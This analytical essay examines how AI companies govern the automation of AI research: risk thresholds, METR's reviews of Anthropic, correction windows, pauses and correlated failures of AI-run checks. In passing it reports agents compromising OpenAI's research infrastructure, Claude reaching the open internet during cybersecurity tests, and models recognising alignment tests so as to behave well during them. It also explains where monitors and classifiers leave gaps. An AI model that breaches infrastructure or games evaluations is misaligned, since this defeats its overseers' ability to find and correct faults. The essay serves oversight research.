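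Public reporting can lag behind that decision. Anthropic's risk reports cover an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. This includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses such risks, but the model may have been in use for some time before that determination. At the rate OpenAI reported for its own agents in August, agents would do about 65 workdays of work per researcher in those 30 days, which contain about 21 working days.

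Some internal models never reach the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August risk report disclosed a "Model 2" that Anthropic had no plans to release. Looking only at released models may lead an examiner to misjudge how fast a company is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's internal models to the public ones raised an estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

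Outside evaluators have begun to examine internal use separately from release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of the misalignment risks from AI agents inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and the company confined work on the model to more secure environments.

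In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI's researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The computing power they used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had accounted for about a quarter of the computing power in these workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction reduced work on the model that worried the company, but most of the freed capacity went to other models. A company that wants to slow its research as a whole also has to decide what happens to that capacity.

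An internal approval should also list which parts of the pipeline the model may work on, because a model that is safe enough to plot graphs may not be safe enough to repair the software that will test its successor.

### What an AI could do in the decision

AI systems already supply much of the evidence for these decisions. Claude has debugged its own evaluation software and reviewed millions of transcripts, and auditor models search for failures before a release. OpenAI used an AI classifier to measure how often its agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, which is one way it tracks its progress toward automated research.

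Models also monitor other models after release. Anthropic runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It also plans to log all critical internal AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behavior by employees or models, and training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution.

| Role for an AI | Documented or only possible | A fault to look for |
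|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Documented | Runs or whole tests missing without explanation |
| Draft the risk report | Possible | Doubts in the evidence that the draft leaves out |
| Forecast whether a model will meet a threshold | Possible | Forecasts that are too low again and again |
| Propose where the threshold should lie | Possible | A line that moves after someone has seen the scores |
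| Watch the model after release | Documented | Places where the monitor does not run |
| Decide on use or release | Possible | Approval that nobody could have refused |

The monitoring fault in the table has already happened. According to The Next Web, Anthropic first deployed models with its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations, 133 million in all, until April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised a past risk rating because of it. When a release decision relies on a safeguard, the developer needs to know that the safeguard covers every route to the model. The developer can test this with little effort by sending a harmless message that should trigger the classifier through each route every day, and raising an alarm if the classifier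 misses one.

Drafting a report is more than clerical work because the draft determines what busy readers see first. A doubtful result is easy to bury in an appendix when a report runs to 186 pages, as Anthropic's did in August. One safeguard is for a person to write the main conclusion from the raw results before reading the AI's draft, then compare the two.

Forecasts are becoming more important because Anthropic's acceleration threshold can depend on what the company expects from future models. Anthropic makes such forecasts, though it has not said that an AI produces them. If an AI did, the company could also have it predict many smaller results, such as the next model's benchmark scores, and check those predictions later. Suppose it gave ten separate events a 20% chance each, and six happened. If its forecasts were accurate, six or more would happen less than 1% of the time, so the company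 should stop relying on its low estimates.

A model that proposes the threshold could determine the outcome without forecasting anything. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 50 to 55 clears the model that scored 52. There may be a good technical argument for 55, but the company should consider it before testing, and people who are not responsible for the release date should approve the threshold.

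At both Anthropic and OpenAI, people still make the final decision about whether to release a model. The closest documented example of an AI deciding on its own is a classifier that blocks a reply without human approval, which is a much smaller decision than releasing a model.

Anthropic warns that people could still sign off on a model's use or release but lose control of the evidence behind that decision. Once AI can automate research, models might do "much of the research and analysis that underpins risk assessment" and might also be good at deception. At that point, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence, including careful study of whether AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow it if other companies don't.

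### How METR judged Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

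METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, explains why the survey was weak evidence. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have been unanimous agreement that it was unlikely. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

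Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the others strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on worrying answers is still biased, because it misses employees who misread the question and gave a reassuring answer, just as a repair that examines only failed tests misses tests that were wrongly passed.

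The survey's wording may also have led employees to give lower answers. They read that the company would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR's most important objection was that the argument itself rules out only full automation. Even if Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, AI might still speed it up dramatically. People could choose the direction while AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results.

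METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but the evidence from public use existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so people deciding whether to release a new model don't have it.

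Anthropic's next report, in August, still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is, it did so with noticeably less conviction because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

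*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the figures behind the disagreement. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97. An estimate this close to the threshold is weak evidence that the true factor is below it. If the standard error were only 0.2, there would be about a 44% chance that the true factor was at least 2. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly explhains much of the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July, so the two sides were fairly close.

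The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. For the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an employee. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) based its conclusions only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither.

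In November, METR published a separate measurement of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. This time it had much more internal data but could publish less of what it had seen. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can see that an outside group examined the evidence, but they have to trust METR's judgment on the most important parts.

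### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe these risks to investors. In its October 26 filing, it warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said in the same filing that it has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors on its own without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible.

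Four days later, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, based on METR's findings, the company had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The day before, the company had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." That judgment is compatible with the later statement, which is about where the research is heading rather than any single model.

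A threshold that includes expectations can help a company decide in time. Benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for a clear trend may decide too late. But outsiders have much more trouble checking a forecast than examining past scores. As Zinner points out, the filing does not identify the future models or give the size and timing of the acceleration, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts it had seen.

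The consequences are also unclear, and Anthropic says it is "evaluating the implications." Its policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If the company has met the threshold but no current model has, it could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. An examiner should ask Anthropic to settle whether it does before its next risk report.

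### Perplexity as a shared limit

Definitions that refer to one company's staff or past progress are hard to compare across companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a simpler measure, which is how well a model predicts text after pretraining (Pachocki, November 2026). He argues that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

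Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, where lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has measured loss since GPT-3.5 on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

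Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits and promise not to cross the first until their ability to monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone. One advantage of using loss for these limits is that a developer can measure it at the end of pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent or begun work on a successor. Loss also reflects improvements in method that a limit on computing power would miss, as a METR employee points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

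Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but found serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the large gains in ability that come later, from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. If companies capped only pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

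In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to those companies, particularly if a cap left them with no other way to improve their models.

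The companies' numbers are not comparable yet, because each company measures loss on its own code. Repetitive code is easy to predict, so the same model could have a lower loss at one company than at another. When AI writes most of a company's code, as it does at Anthropic, adding new code to the test collection could also lower the loss without any gain in ability, because a model may be good at predicting code that a closely related model wrote. Companies can avoid this second problem by keeping the test text fixed.

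A company that measures its own model's loss on private text can change the text, or let some of it into the training data, without anyone outside noticing. The Rupture Brief points out that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman names an outside verifier. Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. To check this measure, an evaluator would first run each company's model on the same text, which none of the companies had seen.

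## How much time people have to correct a mistake

People discover some faults in a model only after a company has approved it. By then, the model may have written training data for its successor, graded the successor's answers or repaired the software that tests it. Whether people can still keep the fault out of the successor depends on the correction window, which is the time between when people find and understand the fault and when the successor comes to depend on the faulty model's work.

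Suppose a company begins the main training run for a model's successor 180 days after it starts using the model, and changes become expensive once that run begins. If people need 90 days to find and understand a fault, the correction window is the remaining 90 days. If repairs take 30 days, 60 days are left.

If AI doubles the pace of development, the main run starts after 90 days. People understand the fault only on the day it starts, so the company builds the successor with the fault in place. If AI also halves the time needed to find and fix the fault, 30 days remain before the run.

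| Days | Old pace | Development twice as fast | Development and correction twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between generations | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Finding and understanding the fault | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| Correction window | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Repair | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Time to spare | 60 | −30 | 30 |

The outcome depends on how much correction speeds up relative to development. Finding and fixing the fault originally takes two-thirds of the gap, so correction's speedup has to be more than two-thirds of development's. For example, if development becomes three times as fast, correction has to become more than twice as fast.

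Some steps can't be sped up, such as waiting for enough real use to reveal a rare fault. Suppose these steps take 40 of the 120 days. If everything else, including development, becomes three times as fast, the gap is 60 days but correction takes about 67, so the repair is about a week late.

A developer who doesn't fix a mistake early can still remove the affected data and retrain the successor. But that costs much more than an early repair, and the successor may already be helping to build the model after it.

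Outsiders usually start later than the company's own staff. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers that delay long at the current pace. METR published its review of the report's section on automated research on November 5, 113 days after July 15. In the example with a 90-day gap, the successor's main run would have begun more than three weeks before the review came out.

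### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside estimate of how much a leading developer has accelerated. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models itself.

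METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

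These differences greatly affect the correction window. Suppose a faster pace shortens the 180-day gap in proportion, and correction still takes 120 days. Correction would then finish with 44 days to spare at 1.1 times the old pace and 9 days to spare at 1.4 times, but 25 days late at 1.9 times and 58 days late at 2.9 times. METR's range therefore includes both a fairly comfortable margin and a pace at which nearly every repair comes too late.

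A company that improves its models twice as fast could keep the same release schedule and make each model a larger step up from the last. People would have as much time as before to correct a mistake between releases, but they would have to understand a bigger change in that time.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher described trying many more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

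If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace would have been about 1.2 without it. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6, which is less than the headline figure.

The benchmark figures are public, but Anthropic's redactions make METR's reasons for the 80% estimate much harder to assess. Anthropic said the evidence it removed could help other developers move faster. METR's team was not unanimous and said a true factor near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Still, the estimate was well above at least one informed forecast. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

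### Does a doubled pace need ten times the labor?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reaches a figure of roughly ten in three steps:

1. **Methods have to improve more than twice as fast.** Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, and AI mainly speeds up the methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, methods have to contribute three. If methods had already contributed two of every three units, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
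2. **Labor has to rise by the square of that.** Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas model, a standard formula in economics that multiplies inputs after raising each to a power. If labor and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times computing power. Two to three times the pace then requires four to nine times the labor.
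3. **Discoveries get harder.** Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to add more and more labor just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the gain may need to be about tenfold.

A tenfold gain here means that a researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. That is much more useful than having nine more colleagues, because ten people working on the same problem rarely make progress ten times as fast as one. Cotra says the number is very uncertain and could plausibly be much higher or lower.

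The first two steps are easy to repeat with METR's other estimates. The table assumes that methods and compute once contributed equally to progress, that compute still contributes at its old rate, and that AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress.

| Overall pace compared with before | How much AI speeds up methods | Labor gain needed, before discoveries get harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
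| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 2.9 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

At an overall pace of 1.9, for example, the contribution from methods rises from 1 unit to 2.8. If AI supplies 80% of the extra 1.8, methods would have reached only 1.36 without it. AI therefore speeds up progress in methods by a factor of 2.8/1.36, or about 2.06, whose square is about 4.2. Going from 4.2 to ten would require the growing difficulty of discoveries to more than double the labor needed.

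The estimated labor gain also depends heavily on how much labor matters compared with experiments. Cotra's model weights them equally, at 0.5 each. If labor's weight were 0.7, the estimate would fall from 4.2 to 2.8, and if it were 0.3, it would rise to 11. Cotra's reasoning gives good reason to expect a larger gain in labor than in overall progress, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether the labor gain is threefold or tenfold.

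Reports from staff are also inconclusive. Cotra points out that Anthropic employees estimate an average gain of about 12 times from internal models, but this figure comes from informal Slack polls answered with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In a survey of AI use that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

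Kwa (2026) tries to infer how much more effective AI has made researchers from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. Kwa calculates that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as effective. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. One reply suggests that people may be testing more ideas in code and finding good ones about as often as before, in which case much of the extra code adds little.

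Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a true fourfold speedup as one where Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all its AI assistance in exchange for each technical employee doing four hours of work in every hour. According to the essay, Anthropic's models were very unlikely to have been that useful in the spring, when the company reported its fourfold survey result. An examiner can ask staff to make the same comparison, because it makes them count meetings and thinking as well as coding.

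### When the acceleration sustains itself

AI can double the pace of research once without causing it to keep accelerating. For acceleration to continue without extra people or computing power, each improvement has to speed up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes*, discusses a new economic model of whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration.

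Suppose each generation doubles the labor that AI and people can supply together, but computing power for experiments stays the same. With Cotra's equal weights for labor and computing power, research becomes √2, or about 1.41, times as fast with each generation.

If AI makes research 1.41 times faster with each generation, and each generation takes 1.2 times as much research as the last, the gap between generations shrinks from 180 days to 153, then 130, then 110. If each generation takes 1.6 times as much research, the gap grows from 180 days to 204 and then 230, even though AI is helping more each time.

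In the case where the gaps between generations shrink, a correction process that takes 120 days finishes with 10 days to spare in the second shorter gap but too late in the third. A developer who changes nothing until a correction misses its deadline may therefore act a generation too late.

The doubled pace in METR's estimate could be the start of a series of shrinking gaps between generations, or a single jump to a new steady speed. To tell which, we would need to know whether the pace keeps rising across several generations while staff and computing power grow at their old rates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is.

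### Reasons to expect less

Computing power is the most obvious limit on how much AI can speed up AI development. Suppose an improvement takes one day of staff work and one day of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the staff work ten times as fast, the two days become 1.1, so the whole process is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the staff work took no time, the whole process would be only twice as fast.

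METR's central estimate implies that AI has sped up methods by about 2.1 times, slightly more than this strict limit would allow. If that is right, researchers may be choosing better experiments or running them more efficiently. If the true figure is closer to 1.4, the limit remains plausible. OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

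Human review will likewise limit the pace of development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, as Anthropic points out. AI can make a whole project ten times as fast only if the parts it doesn't speed up make up no more than a tenth of the original work. If those parts, such as direction and review, made up a fifth, AI could make the project at most five times as fast.

Human review slows development, but it also gives people more time to correct a mistake before the next generation of models. A company that removes this review to move faster shortens that time and loses one of its ways of finding faults. When a company reports a large speedup, an examiner should ask which human checks it dropped to achieve it.

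Some checks disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell this year as coding agents took over much of that work, and one team stopped the sessions. This saves time, but researchers who no longer compare their problems may be slower to notice that they have the same one.

AI's weaknesses as an independent researcher are another reason for caution. Anthropic reports that Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue still has large gaps, and at OpenAI people still had to step in during more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed successfully.

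Work that passes a test may still be unusable. In a study published in March, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing code changes by recent AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The agents might do better with feedback from people, but giving feedback and sorting good changes from bad both take time that reviewers could have spent finding faults.

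None of this rules out METR's estimate, since AI can greatly speed up people's work without making important discoveries by itself. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

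Some critics reject the idea of runaway improvement. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science already improves its own tools and methods, yet its progress stays roughly linear while the resources it uses grow exponentially. He said this happens because each new discovery takes more effort and new bottlenecks replace old ones.

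Chollet's argument is a good reason not to extend a fast trend indefinitely, but it is less reassuring about the next few generations. People can run out of time to correct a mistake long before progress levels off. In the example with 180-day gaps, the repair would be 30 days late even if the pace doubled once and never rose again.

Revenue growth can also be a misleading sign of acceleration. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But Todd (2026) shows in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, total growth sped up even if neither company's own growth did.

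### Whether safety work keeps up

People can still have time to correct mistakes as AI development gets faster, if finding and fixing faults speeds up enough. Fortune (2026) reported in September that many safety experts fear it won't, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't assume safety work will keep pace. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion. The public therefore doesn't know whether safety work's share is growing or shrinking.

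AI is helping with some of this work. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment closed 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor's results and a strong model's full ability, though their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A fix that works on a small model may therefore need further development before it helps a production-scale one.

In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People already understood these failures and could measure them, so the agents could try a repair, see whether the score improved and try again.

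It is less clear whether AI can judge which safety research is worth doing. In Anthropic's test of research judgment, Mythos Preview's next step was better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. This doesn't settle the question, because the test covered only single steps within a session, such as how to find out why a training run kept crashing, and only at moments when the researcher had taken a detour.

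A company that let models choose its safety projects based on that evidence could run many experiments quickly and still neglect the important ones.

Uneven progress like this may not leave people enough time to correct a mistake. Suppose development runs at double speed and AI makes repairs ten times as fast, but people still need 90 days to find and understand a fault. The repair then takes three days and finishes three days after the successor's main run begins. If AI instead cut the time needed to find and understand the fault by a third, to 60 days, and the repair still took 30 days, it would finish just as the main run began.

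Finding faults may even be getting slower. METR's *Notes* describe a November study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI investigators explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. The researchers found that recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognizes an alignment test can behave well during it, so people may learn of a fault only after months of real use.

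A developer can measure its correction time with records it probably already has. For each serious fault, it can note when the model entered internal use, when someone first saw the fault, when people understood it, when they had a tested repair and when the successor's main training run began. If finding, understanding and repairing faults isn't speeding up as much as development, the developer can see this before a repair comes too late.

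### What happened when OpenAI paused

When people have too little time to correct a mistake, a developer can slow development, but how much this helps depends on which work stops. This summer, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure, but the pause applied only to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned runs of this kind were still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

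Some of the paused capacity was used to correct mistakes. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures. A pause used this way lengthens the time between model generations and also helps people correct mistakes faster.

After the August restriction on Astra, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI says this happened because computing power stays valuable and flexible, so researchers find other uses for it.

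Restricting Astra gives people more time to correct its faults if the successor would have relied on Astra for code or training data. But if another model takes over that work, the successor can arrive on nearly the same date and be affected by that model's faults instead, which people may have spent less time looking for.

Even a complete two-week halt would be short compared with the time correction can take. In the example with development at double speed, it would shorten the delay in the repair from 30 days to 16. OpenAI's new monitoring might slow development for longer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If it covered all research and the pace depended only on computing power, a 90-day gap would become 108 days. The monitoring might also find faults sooner,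 which would give people more time to correct them.

A single company's pause does not slow its competitors. OpenAI's restrictions did not bind Anthropic, which said at the time that it did not need to slow down. A company that voluntarily pauses for a long time therefore loses ground to its competitors, which is one argument for a rule that applies to every leading developer.

### A required wait of 60 to 90 days

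Chan and Huamani report that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. One possible rule would make a leading developer wait, say 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also supported placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies, and they could examine the model during the wait.

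If the whole wait is added to the gap between generations, a 60-day wait in the double-speed example lengthens the gap from 90 days to 150, which turns the 30-day shortfall into 30 days to spare. A 90-day wait restores the original 180-day gap and leaves 60 days to spare.

In practice, the wait could add much less time, because the company could keep building the successor with its older models and bring in the stronger one for the last stages. If half of the work went ahead this way during a 60-day wait, the gap would grow by only about 30 days, just enough for the repair to finish as the successor's main run began. The rule therefore has to specify what the company may do during the wait, as well as which model it may not use.

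The waiting rule also needs a definition of "much stronger". A company could release several small improvements, each too minor to trigger the wait, and end up with a model much stronger than the last one it examined. Comparing each new model with the last one that went through a full wait would prevent this.

A longer wait helps less if nobody investigates the model during it. Some faults appear only in real research work, and people can't find them if the company keeps the model away from all such work. They could look for these faults in a limited trial on copies of real projects, keeping the model's work out of the successor's data and code so that the successor doesn't depend on it.

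A fixed wait can also end too soon. In the example, people need 90 days to understand a fault, so a 60-day wait would end while they were still investigating. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, from August 12 to October 29, even with unusually good access to internal data. METR was measuring the pace of research, a different task from searching one model for faults, but the time it took suggests that 60 days may be too short for a thorough outside review. The rule could let evaluators extend the wait when they have found signs of a serious fault but do not yet understand it.

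## Why checks by related models can fail together

Extra time to correct a fault helps only if some check finds it. A successor may go through a data filter, an AI judge, a set of tests and a risk review. If one model, or several from the same family, does all four jobs, a single weakness can make every check miss the same fault, which engineers call common-cause failure. Passing all four checks then gives less reason to trust the successor than passing four independent ones would.

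Suppose a model has learned to treat an unsafe way of storing passwords as good practice. As a data filter, it gives high scores to code that uses this method. As a judge, it rewards the successor for writing such code. The tests it writes accept the method, and its draft of the risk report mentions no problem. The developer now has four results that agree because they all come from the same mistake.

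Anthropic already relies partly on Claude to check Claude's work. Claude writes most of the company's code, reviews changes to it, scores transcripts and searches them for incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. People approve the report, but much of the evidence they read comes through one family of models.

Checks can also fail together because the reviewers lack the same information, however they were trained. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a written specification can only compare code with itself, not with what people wanted. A second reviewer that also lacks the specification will tend to miss the same faults, even if a different company built it.

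The four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests had a common cause, because one partner had built all the evaluations involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on AI agents, which missed a set containing the fourth incident. The company found that set only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The much wider search that followed still relied on Claude to review the suspicious transcripts.

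### The arithmetic of a shared cause

If three checks each miss 10% of faults and fail independently, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of faults, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that 30% of each check's misses come from a cause that all three share. That cause alone lets 3% of faults past every check. Each check also misses 7% of faults for reasons of its own, but all three rarely miss the same fault this way, so these misses add less than 0.04 percentage points. Together, the three checks miss about 30 faults in 1,000, thirty times as many as before.

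| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if 30% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.00% |

Adding more checks of the same kind after the second barely lowers the total miss rate. Improving the checks may not help much either. Halving each of the three checks' independent misses would lower the total only from 3.04% to about 3.00%, while halving the misses they share would lower it to about 1.5%.

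Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checks. If they miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

*p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

For two checks that each miss 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times *ρ*, so the 3.5% in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. Researchers have measured correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.45 between different models, though on other kinds of task, so the 30% in the example is not an extreme assumption.

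Measuring the overlap between pairs of checks can fail to show how often all the checks miss the same fault. Suppose three checks each miss 100 of 1,000 faults, and any two share 10 misses, the number expected if the checks were independent. If each pair shares a different 10, no fault gets past all three. If every pair shares the same 10, all three checks miss those 10 faults, compared with the one expected from independent checks.

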